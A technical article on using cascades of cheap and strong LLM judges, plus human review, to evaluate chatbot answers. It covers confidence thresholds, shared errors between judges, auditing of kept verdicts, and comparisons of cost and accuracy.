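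Jev was right on 85.4% of judgments when the answers matched in style and on 76.6% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. GPT-6's accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%. Jev trailed GPT-6 most on code and mathematics, by more than 20 points, and hardly at all on judging whether a chatbot should refuse a harmful request.

Jev's confidence also predicted its errors less well when the wrong answer was more elaborate. Its AUROC was 0.76 on those pairs, compared with 0.84 on pairs with matching styles. The table gives the share of Jev's confident verdicts that were wrong, using confidence averaged over both orders of the answers.

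| Jev's confidence | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 7 of 136 (5%) | 26 of 151 (17%) |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 13 of 249 (5%) | 26 of 215 (12%) |
| 0.99 or more | 5 of 454 (1%) | 5 of 354 (1%) |

On the 1,500 pairs with an elaborate wrong answer, a cascade with a threshold of 0.9 would score 89.1%, one point below GPT-6 alone, which amounts to 15 fewer correct verdicts. Jev made 57 confident mistakes on these pairs, and GPT-6 would have corrected at least 15 of them. A threshold of 0.99 would recover the lost point but would escalate 76% of the pairs.

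An operator who set the threshold using ordinary pairs would not anticipate the problem, because a threshold of 0.9 lost nothing when the styles matched. Swapping the order of the answers would not reveal it either. An average confidence of 0.9 over the two orders requires at least 0.8 in each, so Jev chose the same wrong answer both times on all 57 pairs.

### Answers with nothing to check them against

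Li and colleagues also gave judges 200 chatbot replies to general questions. Human annotators had labelled half of the replies as containing false or invented facts. The judges received the question and the reply but no evidence, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training.

| Judge | Accuracy | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 53.5% | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 54.0% | 0.94 | 0.48 |
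| GPT-5.4 | 56.0% | 0.96 | 0.51 |

All three judges were close to the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, but still reported confidence above 0.9 on average. Two versions of the small open model Laya also scored at chance. No confidence threshold helps here, because the judges' confidence was unrelated to their errors. Passing more replies to GPT-5.4 would not help much either, because it was only 2.5 points more accurate than Jev on these replies, a difference that could be due to chance.

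Wrong labels may explain part of the failure. The researchers rechecked HaluEval's question-answering labels, which were often wrong, but they did not recheck the labels in this set or run GPT-6 on it. An operator can't tell from the judges' confidence whether the judges or the labels are wrong.

The same three judges agreed with about 69% to 70% of the labels when they checked summaries against the source document, and the AUROC of Jev's confidence rose to 0.69. The summaries differ from the general replies in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having the source document. Still, an operator who wants to check facts has good reason to give the judge documents before adjusting any threshold.

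### Errors that judges share

Rao and Callison-Burch provide the broadest evidence on shared errors in judging. They compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three low-priced LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). The judges applied rubrics to 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion.

The researchers used seven public benchmarks with human labels and divided them into nine panels. Two panels, covering chemistry answers and chatbots' replies to health questions, had yes-or-no criteria. The other seven, covering essays by language learners, chatbot dialogues, and answers to general questions, mostly used rating scales. Every judge read the same criteria, without examples or tuning.

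The researchers took each decision model's 12 most confident errors on each of the seven rating panels, 84 errors per model, and counted how often the three LLM judges gave the same wrong rating. Judges could repeat an error because they all grade harshly, so the comparison needs a baseline. If Jev gives an essay a 2 for grammar when the label is 4, the baseline is how often Gemini gives a 2 to other essays with a grammar label of 4.

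When Jev rated an item wrongly, 242 of the 252 LLM verdicts (96.0%) repeated its wrong rating, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For Decider's errors, 218 of 252 verdicts (86.5%) did, compared with an expected 47.9%. Asking the LLM judges to reason more made no difference to the result for Jev. Each company's more expensive model also repeated the errors, in 94.8% of verdicts for Jev's errors (52.0% expected) and 79.8% for Decider's (47.8% expected).

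These counts can understate the overlap, because a judge can be wrong in the same direction without giving the same rating. On the learner essays, all 36 of the LLM judges' verdicts on Decider's most confident errors were wrong. In 20 of them, the judge's rating was even further below the label than Decider's.

On every rating panel, the LLM judges repeated Jev's errors most often when Jev was most confident, at rates of 80.5% to 92.8%. A cascade is least likely to pass on these confident errors, but doing so would have corrected few of them. This also helps explain why cascades in this study gained so little accuracy.

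However, many of these may not be real errors. Six of the seven rating panels had several human raters per item, and the raters disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors in those six panels. A judge that contradicts the average rating on such an item may still agree with one of the raters.

Rounding adds to the problem. On the learner essays, the researchers got 46.8% of the labels by rounding up an average that fell halfway between two levels. If one rater gives 3 and another 4, the label becomes 4, and a judge that answers 3 is counted as wrong. Decider's average rating was 0.46 levels below the average label, but almost equal to it when the labels were rounded down instead.

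Disagreement among raters can't explain all the repeated errors, since the judges also repeated errors on items where all the raters agreed. But only ten of Jev's 72 items had full agreement, so the 96% figure is a weak estimate of how often judges share errors that a person would clearly recognise.

Li and colleagues' JudgeBench results need the same caution. Jev and GPT-6 both disagreed with the label on 15 pairs, compared with about five expected if their errors were independent. But the human check clearly supported the label on only four of the 15 and the judges' answer on one, and was indecisive on the other ten.

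Work on question answering, where the right answers are less open to dispute, also finds many shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The rate was 60% on a public leaderboard with 71 models, against 33% for random choices, and 42% on another with 349 models, against 13% for random choices.

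Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A fallback from another company may therefore still repeat many of the first judge's errors. A stronger fallback can still be a good choice because it makes fewer errors overall, though the errors it does make are more likely to be ones the first judge also makes.

Shared errors can also bias an evaluation. If a judge would have given a wrong answer itself, it tends to mark that answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, and often overrated models from their own company most. This bias can favour one chatbot over another in a comparison, and adding more cases does not remove it. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons, one system seemed significantly better only if they ignored the judges'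 shared errors.

### Labels only for doubtful cases

In normal operation, a cascade produces human labels only for the cases that reach a reviewer. In the three-stage example, reviewers label 80 of the 1,000 cases, so there are no human labels to reveal the 57 mistakes among the other 920.

Because confident mistakes are never passed on, a cascade can seem to improve while it gets worse. If the provider updates the first judge and the new version is more confident but no more accurate, fewer cases reach the stronger model and the reviewers. Costs fall and reviewers find fewer errors, but confident mistakes increase.

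Medical researchers call the same problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among people who have a biopsy, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

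That figure is much too high because most people with normal scans never had a biopsy. Begg and Greenes (1983) proposed a correction that applies the cancer rate among people who had a biopsy to everyone with the same scan result. Two thirds of the biopsies after abnormal scans found cancer, which implies about 67 cancers among the 100 people with abnormal scans. One in eight biopsies after normal scans found cancer, which implies about 50 among the 400 people with normal scans. The scan therefore detected about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

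The correction works if the decision to verify a patient depends only on the scan result. It fails if doctors also consider other information about the patient, as *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains. If they chose the 40 people with normal scans because of worrying symptoms, one in eight would be too high a rate for the other 360. An operator who learns about mistakes that were never passed on only from user complaints has the same problem, because people complain about some mistakes far more than others.

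The correction is also unreliable when it depends on only a few missed cases. If the 40 biopsies had found four cancers instead of five, the estimate would have been 63% instead of 57%. If they had found six, it would have been 53%.

A cascade is in a worse position than the hospital because it verifies none of the cases it keeps. The operator cannot estimate how often the judge is wrong on kept cases from labels on escalated cases alone, and has to label some of the kept cases too.

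### Auditing kept cases

The simplest remedy is to have people check a random sample of kept cases. If they find no mistakes in n cases, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is roughly 3/n, by the same arithmetic as for thresholds. For 300 cases, the bound is about 1% with no mistakes, 1.6% with one and 2.6% with three. At $0.60 per label, auditing 300 cases costs $180.

A random sample of all kept cases can miss a problem in a small part of the workload. Suppose a cascade keeps 10,000 cases a month, and the operator labels 100 of each kind:

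| Kind of case | Kept cases | Labelled | Mistakes found | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | 7,000 | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Factual questions | 2,000 | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| Code and mathematics | 1,000 | 100 | 12 | 12% |

To estimate the overall error rate, the operator weights each kind's error rate by its share of kept cases, which gives 0.7 × 1% + 0.2 × 4% + 0.1 × 12% = 2.7%. Dividing 17 mistakes by 300 labels would give 5.7%, which is too high because code and mathematics make up a third of the sample but only a tenth of kept cases. A simple random sample of 300 would contain about 30 code and mathematics cases with three or four mistakes among them, too few to show clearly that this kind has the highest error rate.

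The strata can also be bands of confidence or types of verdict. In the RM-Bench results, errors were concentrated at confidences between 0.90 and 0.99. If a first judge can clear replies but never reject them, all the mistakes it doesn't pass on are among the replies it cleared.

The operator should also run the fallback, GPT-6, on the audited cases, which costs about $3.60 for 300 verdicts. If GPT-6 correctly judges 10 of the 12 code and mathematics cases that the cheap judge got wrong, the threshold for those cases is too low. If it gets only two right, a stricter threshold won't help much, and those cases need better evidence or a human reviewer.

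Auditing with the fallback model instead of people would save money but would miss every error the two models share. Where Jev's confidence was 1, Jev and GPT-6 each disagreed with about 51 labels, almost all of them the same ones, so an audit by GPT-6 alone would have flagged almost none of these cases.

An audit also needs accurate labels. If 2% of the labels are wrong, 300 cases will contain about six apparent mistakes even if the judge is always right, and the operator can't show that the judge's error rate is below 1%. A second person can check every apparent mistake, but this won't catch cases where the first person wrongly agreed with the judge.

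Li and colleagues partly addressed this by mixing in 20 items on which both judges had matched the label. The annotator didn't know which items these were. If the annotator had reviewed only disputed items, knowing that a judge was probably wrong might have influenced the decisions. The final human decision matched the label on 18 of the 20 items and was indecisive on the other two.

People may also disagree about what counts as a mistake. The researchers had an LLM judge the same items as a second opinion. It agreed with the human annotator on 93% of the HaluEval items but only 58% of the RewardBench ones. When judgments are matters of taste, an audit may therefore be unable to show that an error rate is as low as 1%.

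The audit has to continue because the workload and the models change. In the three-stage example, having reviewers check a random 1% of the 920 cases decided by models would add about 4,600 units to a cost of 47,000. At that rate, collecting 300 audited verdicts from the first judge would take about 43,000 new cases. A team with fewer cases would have to audit a larger share.

### Searching where mistakes cluster

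Random audits are an inefficient way to find individual mistakes. If 1% of kept verdicts are wrong, people label 100 cases on average to find one. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) presents a method that finds more mistakes with the same number of labels. In the paper, "unknown unknowns" are cases where a model is confident and wrong.

One example is an image classifier trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats. Colour separates the two groups perfectly, so the classifier may learn to use colour alone and confidently call a white dog a cat. Its mistakes cluster, so finding one misclassified white dog is a good reason to check other white animals.

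The method first divides the confident cases into groups with similar features and similar confidence. A short description defines each group, such as "white animal, confidence above 0.9". It then decides which group to sample next with a bandit algorithm, a procedure that balances exploring uncertain options against exploiting good ones. The algorithm labels one case from each group, and after that chooses the group with the highest value of

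average reward so far + uncertainty bonus

The reward is 1 if a label reveals a mistake and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty for using the label. The bonus is larger for groups with few labels. A simplified version omits the penalty and uses a bonus of √(2 ln N / n), where N is the total number of labels so far and n is the number in that group.

Suppose an operator has labelled 60 kept cases in three groups. The labels show no mistakes in 30 everyday chats, two in 20 factual questions, and three in 10 pairs with very different formatting. Each group's score is its mistake rate plus a bonus that is larger for groups with fewer labels. The scores are 0 + 0.52, 0.10 + 0.64 and 0.30 + 0.90, so the next label goes to the formatting group. As the search finds a group's mistakes, fewer remain and the group's score should fall, so the full method gives recent labels more weight.

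Lakkaraju and colleagues report that the method worked on text and image classification with several kinds of model. It does no better than random sampling if confident mistakes are scattered rather than clustered, or if they share a property that the available features don't capture. It also can't estimate the overall error rate, because it samples where mistakes are common, so an operator needs the random audit for that.

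Once the search finds a cluster, the operator can send similar cases to the fallback regardless of the first judge's confidence. This may catch fewer mistakes per escalated case than expected. The RM-Bench results give an example, assuming a workload in which the more elaborate answer is right in half the pairs and wrong in the other half. At a threshold of 0.9, Jev's kept verdicts were wrong 57 times in 952 (6%) when they favoured the more elaborate answer and 14 times in 677 (2%) when they favoured the plainer one. Escalating every verdict for the more elaborate answer would cover most of the mistakes but would send 16 or 17 cases to the fallback for each mistake covered.

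### First judges that err differently

Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that developers design future decision models to correctly handle the cases that LLM judges get wrong. Building the judge differently isn't enough, because Jev's most confident errors were mostly the same as those of LLM judges that reason before answering.

Different errors help directly only on escalated cases, where the fallback can correct more of the first judge's errors.

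Kept mistakes are also easier to find when the two judges make different errors. In the 1,000-case example, suppose the fallback rechecks the kept cases. If its 22 errors on those cases are all among the first judge's 35, the two judges would disagree on 13 cases, and 22 mistakes would stay hidden. If none of the errors overlap, they would disagree on 57 cases, including all 35 of the first judge's mistakes, and people could settle those disagreements. The recheck would cost 14,000 units, so an operator would probably run it on only a sample.

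Training a judge to make different mistakes requires human-labeled examples that LLM judges get wrong, because labels written by an LLM would pass on that model's mistakes. Decider's published training code labels synthetic examples with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same family as one of the judges in the study. Rao and Callison-Burch name shared training data as one possible source of the overlap, but they did not train the kind of judge they recommend.

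## Cost and accuracy compared with single judges and full human review

An operator can compare evaluation methods by plotting cost per case on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A single judge is one point, while a cascade is a curve because its cost and accuracy change with its threshold. The points that no other method beats on both measures form the cost-accuracy frontier.

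### What a cascade has to beat

In the 1,000-case example, the first judge costs 1 unit and is 85.0% accurate, the fallback costs 20 units and is 93.0% accurate, and the two-judge cascade costs 7 units and is 91.7% accurate. The cascade therefore costs 65% less than the fallback alone, and its accuracy is 1.3 percentage points lower.

That comparison doesn't show whether the first judge's confidence scores helped, because escalating cases at random would also cost less than the fallback. On the plot, random escalation follows a straight line from the first judge alone to both judges run on every case. At a cost of 7 units, it would reach 87.4% accuracy. To reach 91.7%, it would have to escalate 84% of cases, at a cost of about 17.8 units. The confidence scores therefore add 4.3 points at the same cost, or save nearly 11 units at the same accuracy. Fanconi and van der Schaar drew such a line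 in their plots and counted a cascade as useful only above it. Nandakishore's cascades that started with CLM stayed within a point of random escalation.

The random policy should match the cascade's spending, not its number of escalated cases, because hard cases cost more to judge. In one comparison by Li and colleagues, the cascade escalated 23% of items but spent 33% of what it would cost to have GPT-6 judge them all, so a random policy with the same budget could escalate about a third of the items.

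The toughest baseline is the best single judge available, whether or not the cascade uses it. Suppose a third judge costs 6 units and is right on 92% of cases. It would beat the example cascade on both cost and accuracy, even though the cascade lies well above its own straight line. As with thresholds, a fair comparison chooses the best judge on cases separate from those used to compare it with the cascade.

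### Jev and GPT-6 on 1,610 pairs

The best-documented judge cascade with a strong fallback goes from Jev to GPT-6. Its threshold of 0.9 was fixed in advance on 96 labelled pairs, and Li and colleagues then used stored verdicts to simulate the cascade on 1,610 other pairs.

| | RewardBench | JudgeBench | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1,340 | 270 | 1,610 |
| Jev alone, both orders | 92.8% | 81.3% | 90.9% |
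| Cascade | 93.7% | 92.2% | 93.4% |
| GPT-6 alone | 92.4% | 93.0% | 92.5% |
| Cascade minus GPT-6, points | +1.27 | −0.74 | +0.93 |
| 95% interval | +0.45 to +2.03 | −2.22 to +0.74 | +0.24 to +1.66 |
| Share of GPT-6's fee | 27% | 67% | 41% |

In verdicts, the cascade gained 17 on RewardBench and lost 2 on JudgeBench. The escalated pairs contained 85% of Jev's errors.

The pooled column depends heavily on the mix of pairs. An earlier version of the study used 510 of these pairs, just over half from JudgeBench. With the same threshold and stored verdicts, the cascade scored 0.59 points below GPT-6 and cost 57% as much. It gained nothing over GPT-6 on the 240 RewardBench pairs in that smaller set, so its lead comes entirely from the 1,100 pairs added later. The column that most resembles an operator's workload is a better guide than the pooled average. On the 570 harder pairs of the live test,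 the cascade tied with GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the fee.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision models, cites a saving for a judge cascade that is larger than the 59% in the pooled column and closer to the saving on RewardBench alone.

Based on the fees that Li and colleagues report, GPT-6 costs about $8.50 per 1,000 RewardBench pairs and about $24 per 1,000 JudgeBench pairs, which are longer and harder. At a threshold of 0.9, the cascade saves about $6 per 1,000 pairs on RewardBench and $8 on JudgeBench, so it saves more money on JudgeBench even though the percentage saved is smaller.

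Li and colleagues compared the cascade with random escalation in a separate sweep of thresholds over 4,850 items, including the HaluEval answers. The threshold shown is again 0.9, but here they measured the results for every threshold on the same items.

| | Cascade | Random escalation, same fee | GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.8% | 92.8% | 92.5% |
| JudgeBench | 92.3% | 89.0% | 93.1% |
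| HaluEval | 88.2% | 87.5% | 88.4% |
| All items | 90.2% | 89.0% | 90.0% |

The cascade compares best with GPT-6 on RewardBench, but its largest lead over random escalation is on JudgeBench, at 3.3 points. Jev and GPT-6 are about equally accurate on RewardBench, so the choice of pairs to send to GPT-6 matters less there. On JudgeBench they are 12 points apart, so choosing the right pairs matters a lot, even though the cascade ends up slightly less accurate than GPT-6.

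### Waiting times

When Li and colleagues ran the cascade live on the 510 pairs, the median time per pair was 0.27 seconds, compared with 2.10 seconds for GPT-6 alone. The median exaggerates the improvement because the cascade escalated 46.5% of the pairs, just under half, so the median pair was one that Jev decided alone. If the cascade had escalated a few per cent more, the median would have been close to GPT-6's. On the JudgeBench pairs, it escalated 65%, and the median saving was only 0.14 seconds.

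The cascade's average wait was about 1.3 seconds, estimated by treating the median waits for kept and escalated pairs (0.18 and 2.50 seconds) as averages. Waits for the slowest pairs hardly improved. The cascade finished 95% of pairs within 4.26 seconds, compared with 4.49 seconds for GPT-6.

These differences rarely matter for a batch of stored chatbot answers, because an operator can send many requests at once. They matter for a filter that checks each reply before a user sees it. Such a filter has to allow for the slow cases, where the cascade is no faster than its fallback.

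### GPT-5.6 as the rival

GPT-6 was the most expensive judge in the study, but GPT-5.6 scored 91.1% on the 4,850 items, 1.1 points more than GPT-6, for half the fee. Saving money relative to GPT-6 on these items therefore doesn't require a cascade, since switching to GPT-5.6 is enough.

| On the 4,850 items | Accuracy | Fee per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 88.3% | under $0.10 |
| GPT-6 alone | 90.0% | $7.60 |
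| GPT-5.6 alone | 91.1% | about $3.80 |
| Jev, then GPT-6 | 90.2% | $2.50 |
| Jev, then GPT-5.6 | 91.2% | $1.30 |

The cascade from Jev to GPT-6 costs less than GPT-5.6 alone but is 0.9 points less accurate. For the same $2.50 per 1,000 items, an operator could run Jev on everything and send about 65% of the items, picked at random, to GPT-5.6. By linear interpolation between the two models' accuracies, that would score about 90.2%, the same as the cascade. In this case, picking out the doubtful items improved accuracy no more than choosing a better fallback model would have.

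With GPT-5.6 as the fallback, the cascade is as accurate as GPT-5.6 alone for about a third of the fee. Each correct verdict it adds to Jev's costs 5 cents, compared with 13 cents for the cascade that ends with GPT-6. However, this result uses a threshold that looks good in hindsight. The looser threshold, which was fixed in advance, lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench.

On the 1,610 pairs, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the most accurate of the twelve judges tried as fallbacks, at 93.0% each. The cascade reached 93.4%, which is 0.9 points above GPT-6 but only 0.4 above those two. However, the cascade showed Jev each pair in both orders, while GPT-5.6 judged each pair only once. Averaging GPT-5.6 over both orders raised its accuracy by about 0.5 points on these pairs, which would put it level with the cascade and cost roughly as much as one GPT-6 call.

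A much cheaper judge is enough if the workload contains only ordinary preferences. The Skywork reward model, which has no API fee, scored 94.0% on the 1,500 RewardBench pairs, against 93.8% for the cascade at a threshold of 0.9. But Skywork scored only 71.1% on JudgeBench, so an operator who relies on it alone has to know in advance that the workload contains no cases like those in JudgeBench.

### Cascades for grading with rubrics

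Rao and Callison-Burch replayed cascades from Jev to their three low-priced LLM judges on all nine panels. They compared each cascade with the stricter baseline, the best single judge on that panel. The candidates for best judge included the LLM judges and Jev itself, with the question asked in other ways.

They set thresholds by cross-fitting. They split each panel's texts at random into two halves, chose the threshold, the fallback and the best single judge on one half, and measured the results on the other. They averaged these results over 50 splits.

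| Panel | Best single judge | Its accuracy | Cascade minus best judge, points | Cost to match the best LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers | Jev | 81.0% | −1.0 | 7% |
| Health replies | Gemini | 79.6% | +1.5 | 16% |
| Learner essays | Gemini | 29.8% | −0.1 | 100% |
| Dialogue turns | Jev, as a score | 70.7% | −7.3 | 46% |
| Whole dialogues | Gemini | 59.7% | −0.9 | 78% |
| Assistant replies | Gemini | 54.3% | −0.9 | 36% |
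| Answers to general questions | GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.5% | +0.6 | 39% |
| Replies about a topic | Gemini | 70.6% | −0.7 | 48% |
| Replies in character | Gemini | 74.6% | +0.8 | 31% |

The cascades trail the best single judge on six of nine panels and never lead it by more than 1.5 points. Most of the gaps are small, and they average −0.1 points when the dialogue turns are excluded. Even thresholds chosen with hindsight gave a lead of at most 2.0 points.

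The choice of baseline mattered a lot on the dialogue turns. The cascade started by asking Jev to choose among labelled options. Asking Jev instead for a score on an ordered scale, and decoding the answer slightly differently, gave a better judge than the cascade for about the price of Jev alone. An operator who had compared the cascade only with its fallback would have missed this better option.

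The last column uses an easier baseline, the best LLM judge excluding Jev. It gives the cost of a cascade that matches this judge as a share of the judge's own cost. The share is below half on seven panels. It is 7% on the chemistry answers, largely because Jev alone was more accurate than every LLM judge, so a cascade could match them with hardly any escalation. On the learner essays, Jev's confidence was unrelated to its errors, and matching Gemini required sending it nearly everything.

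These savings also depend on how the operator sends the criteria to the LLM judges. In the main experiment, each request contained one criterion, so a judge reread the essay for every criterion. When Rao and Callison-Burch put the whole rubric into one request, the number of requests fell from 5,003 to 1,021, and the LLM judges' costs fell to between 55% and 82% of their previous level. Matching the best LLM judge then cost less than half its price on only four of the nine panels. Batching the criteria saves money without a threshold or a second judge.

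They also tried each company's more expensive model as the fallback. With cross-fitted thresholds, no cascade starting with Jev then beat the best judge of either price tier by more than 1.3 points. Cascades starting with Perplexity's Decider gained even less, mainly because the Decider was the best single judge on six of the nine panels.

### Why the two studies disagree

Li and colleagues found that a cascade beat a strong judge at 41% of its cost, while Rao and Callison-Burch found that cascades mostly failed to beat the best single judge. The results disagree partly because the studies used different baselines. Against the best single judge, the cascade's lead in Li and colleagues' test shrinks to 0.4 points, well within the range that Rao and Callison-Burch found.

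The fallbacks also differ in strength. GPT-6 led Jev by 12 points on the JudgeBench pairs, so escalation had considerable room to improve accuracy. There was little room in Rao and Callison-Burch's 27 paired accuracy comparisons, where Jev was significantly behind the low-priced LLM judges in four and significantly ahead in another four. They did not test any company's strongest model, so their results don't show whether GPT-6 would have done better on these rubrics.

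A judge that reasons longer might not have helped on Rao and Callison-Burch's rating panels, because most of their labels are rounded averages, and reasoning can't tell a judge whether three raters averaged 3.4 or 3.6. Most JudgeBench pairs, by contrast, have one right answer, which such a judge can find. Jev's confidence also predicted its errors less well on the rating panels, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.70, than on any of Li and colleagues' three main benchmarks.

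When checking facts or code, operators can expect a cascade with a strong fallback to keep most of the fallback's accuracy and cost a quarter to three quarters less than using the fallback alone, depending on how hard the cases are. For grading style or engagement on a scale, the cheap judge alone may do as well, so the case for adding a second model is weak.

### Labelling search adverts at Walmart

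The largest deployment with published figures labels search results rather than chatbot answers. *AutoRelAnnotator* (Rokon, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Walmart that rates how well a sponsored product fits a search query, from 0 ("embarrassing") to 4 ("excellent"). Since late 2024, the system has produced over 150 million ratings for training ranking models and measuring search quality.

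The cascade has three models, which the team fine-tuned on 1.2 million labelled query-product pairs: a classifier with 184 million parameters, Google's Gemma with 2 billion and Meta's Llama with 8 billion. If none is confident enough to decide a case, the three vote on it, and no person reviews it.

| Decided by | Share of pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 74.5% | 91.2% |
| Gemma | 12.5% | 86.8% |
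| Llama | 5.9% | 84.5% |
| Vote of all three | 7.1% | 79.2% |

The cascade scored 89.1% overall and Llama alone 88.9%, a difference well within the 0.6-point margin of error. Rokon and colleagues report that the cascade uses half as much computation as Llama alone. The times in their table suggest a bigger saving. The small classifier takes about 5 milliseconds a pair, Gemma 50 and Llama 200, and Llama runs on only 13% of pairs, so the cascade should take 22% of the time Llama takes alone. They do not explain the gap, so half is the safer figure.

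Mixing the two models at random is a hard baseline to beat here because their accuracies are so close. The small classifier alone scored 87.5% in 2.5% of Llama's time. A random mix at half of Llama's cost would score about 88.2%, the same as the cascade before the team calibrated its confidence. Calibrating each model separately for each of the five ratings raised the cascade to 89.1%, so at the reported cost its whole advantage over random escalation came from calibration.

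Fine-tuning improved accuracy far more than cascading did. Without tuning, GPT-4 and Claude 3 scored 68.2% and 70.1% on the same task, about 20 points below the tuned models, and a cascade of the two reached only 71.4%. Those are old models, and current ones would probably narrow the gap. Still, a cascade of untuned judges stays close to the accuracy of the individual judges, while fine-tuning on labelled data can improve all of them.

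That dataset was the main expense. Rokon and colleagues pay $0.50 per human label, so 1.2 million labels would cost $600,000. Llama would need about 8,300 hours on a graphics processor to judge 150 million pairs. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is about $17,000, and the cascade saves half of it. Cascading saves much more when the strong judge is expensive. At the average fee in the sweep above, 150 million verdicts would cost over $1.1 million from GPT-6 alone and about $375,000 from a cascade ending with it.

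### Where full human review falls on the plot

The Walmart team also gives one of the clearest figures for the cost of full human review. Three trained annotators together produce about 3,000 labels a day at $0.50 per label, and a batch of more than 10,000 takes them three to five working days. The cascade returns most jobs in one to three hours. Having people make all 150 million ratings would have cost $75 million and taken the three annotators about 200 years.

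Other human rates run from $0.083 a label in the hate speech study to about $16 for the lawyers. Per 1,000 verdicts, people cost $83 to about $16,000, GPT-6 costs $7.60, and the cascade that ends with GPT-6 costs $2.50. An operator who wants to plot people and models together needs a logarithmic cost axis, because a linear one would put every model in a narrow strip at the left edge.

Replacing GPT-6 alone with the cascade from Jev to GPT-6 saves $5.10 per 1,000 cases. Sending 1% of those cases to a person at $0.50 each costs $5.00, which uses up nearly all of the saving. In a cascade with a human stage, reducing the number of cases people review therefore saves far more than making model calls cheaper, and a more expensive fallback model can pay for itself by sparing reviewers 1% of cases.

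Human reviewers also fall short of 100% agreement. Walmart's annotators agreed with one another on 89% of ratings, about the same as the cascade's 89.1% agreement with their labels, so a second annotator would probably match those labels no better than the cascade does. However, the two figures don't come from a direct comparison, and models trained on the annotators' labels also learn the annotators' habits, including bad ones.

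Rao and Callison-Burch come closest to measuring people and judges on the same cases. On the six panels with several raters, they scored each rater against the rounded average of the other raters, and each judge against the rounded average of all the raters. The table gives the share of exact matches on rating scales.

| Panel | One human rater | Best of three LLM judges | Best decision model |
|---|---|---|---|
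| Learner essays | 51.4% | 29.8% | 51.0% |
| Dialogue turns | 63.8% | 60.6% | 66.7% |
| Whole dialogues | 64.9% | 56.9% | 51.6% |
| Answers to general questions | 55.4% | 71.6% | 71.7% |
| Replies about a topic | 61.7% | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Replies in character | 72.6% | 60.6% | 57.8% |

The raters clearly did better than the best decision model on whole dialogues and on replies in character, matched it on the essays, and did worse on the other three panels. The comparison slightly favours the judges, because each rater is compared with an average over one person fewer, which is noisier. The judges' lead on general questions is also weak evidence of skill, since a rule that looks only at whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer matches 68.1% of those labels.

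Two of these panels allow a comparison of all three options. On the learner essays, a cascade starting with Jev scored about 29.7%, no better than Gemini alone and more than 20 points below a human rater. On the general questions, it scored about 72.1%, slightly above the best LLM judge and nearly 17 points above a human rater. For the other panels, the cascade results mix rating scales with yes-or-no questions, so they aren't comparable with the figures in the table.

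Having a single reviewer check every case is expensive and isn't always the most accurate option. A panel of reviewers would do better, but its accuracy is hard to measure because its own verdicts usually serve as the labels. Full human review makes most sense for a small evaluation. Rating 500 answers once costs $250 at Walmart's rate, takes the three annotators less than a day of work, and doesn't require the labelled cases and checks that a cascade would need first.

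### When a single judge overtakes the cascade

A cascade stays on the cost-accuracy frontier only until a better or cheaper judge comes out. In Lail and Markham's tests, GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest judge, scored 71.4% when it rated each answer eight times, against 71.7% for a single rating from the full GPT-5.4. It cost 40% as much, because one request can return eight ratings and the operator pays for the input text only once. The cascade from Jev to GPT-6 saved about as much on the 1,610 pairs, but it needed a second judge and a threshold. Eight ratings from Claude Haiku 4.5 also did better than the escalation schemes in Lail and Markham's tests.

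Decision models are improving too. The Decider, whose weights are public, scored 89.0% on Li and colleagues' 4,850 items. That is 0.8 points above Jev and equal to the accuracy that random escalation from Jev to GPT-6 reaches for a third of GPT-6's fee. Perplexity charges about half as much for the Decider as TypeSafe does for Jev. The Decider could replace Jev as a first judge, but because it is more accurate, a fallback would improve on it less. Nobody has measured a cascade that starts with the Decider and ends with a judge as strong as GPT-6.

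An operator can swap a better judge into a cascade, as replacing GPT-6 with GPT-5.6 showed, but each swap requires a new threshold and new checks. If an operator spends $60 on 100 calibration labels and $180 on an audit of 300 kept cases, the cascade from Jev to GPT-5.6 must judge 96,000 cases to recover the $240, because it saves about $2.50 per 1,000 cases compared with GPT-5.6 alone. This somewhat overstates the cascade's extra cost, since a careful operator would also want some labels to check GPT-5.6. But a team that judges 10,000 cases a month would need most of a year to break even, and would probably want to change one of the judges before then.
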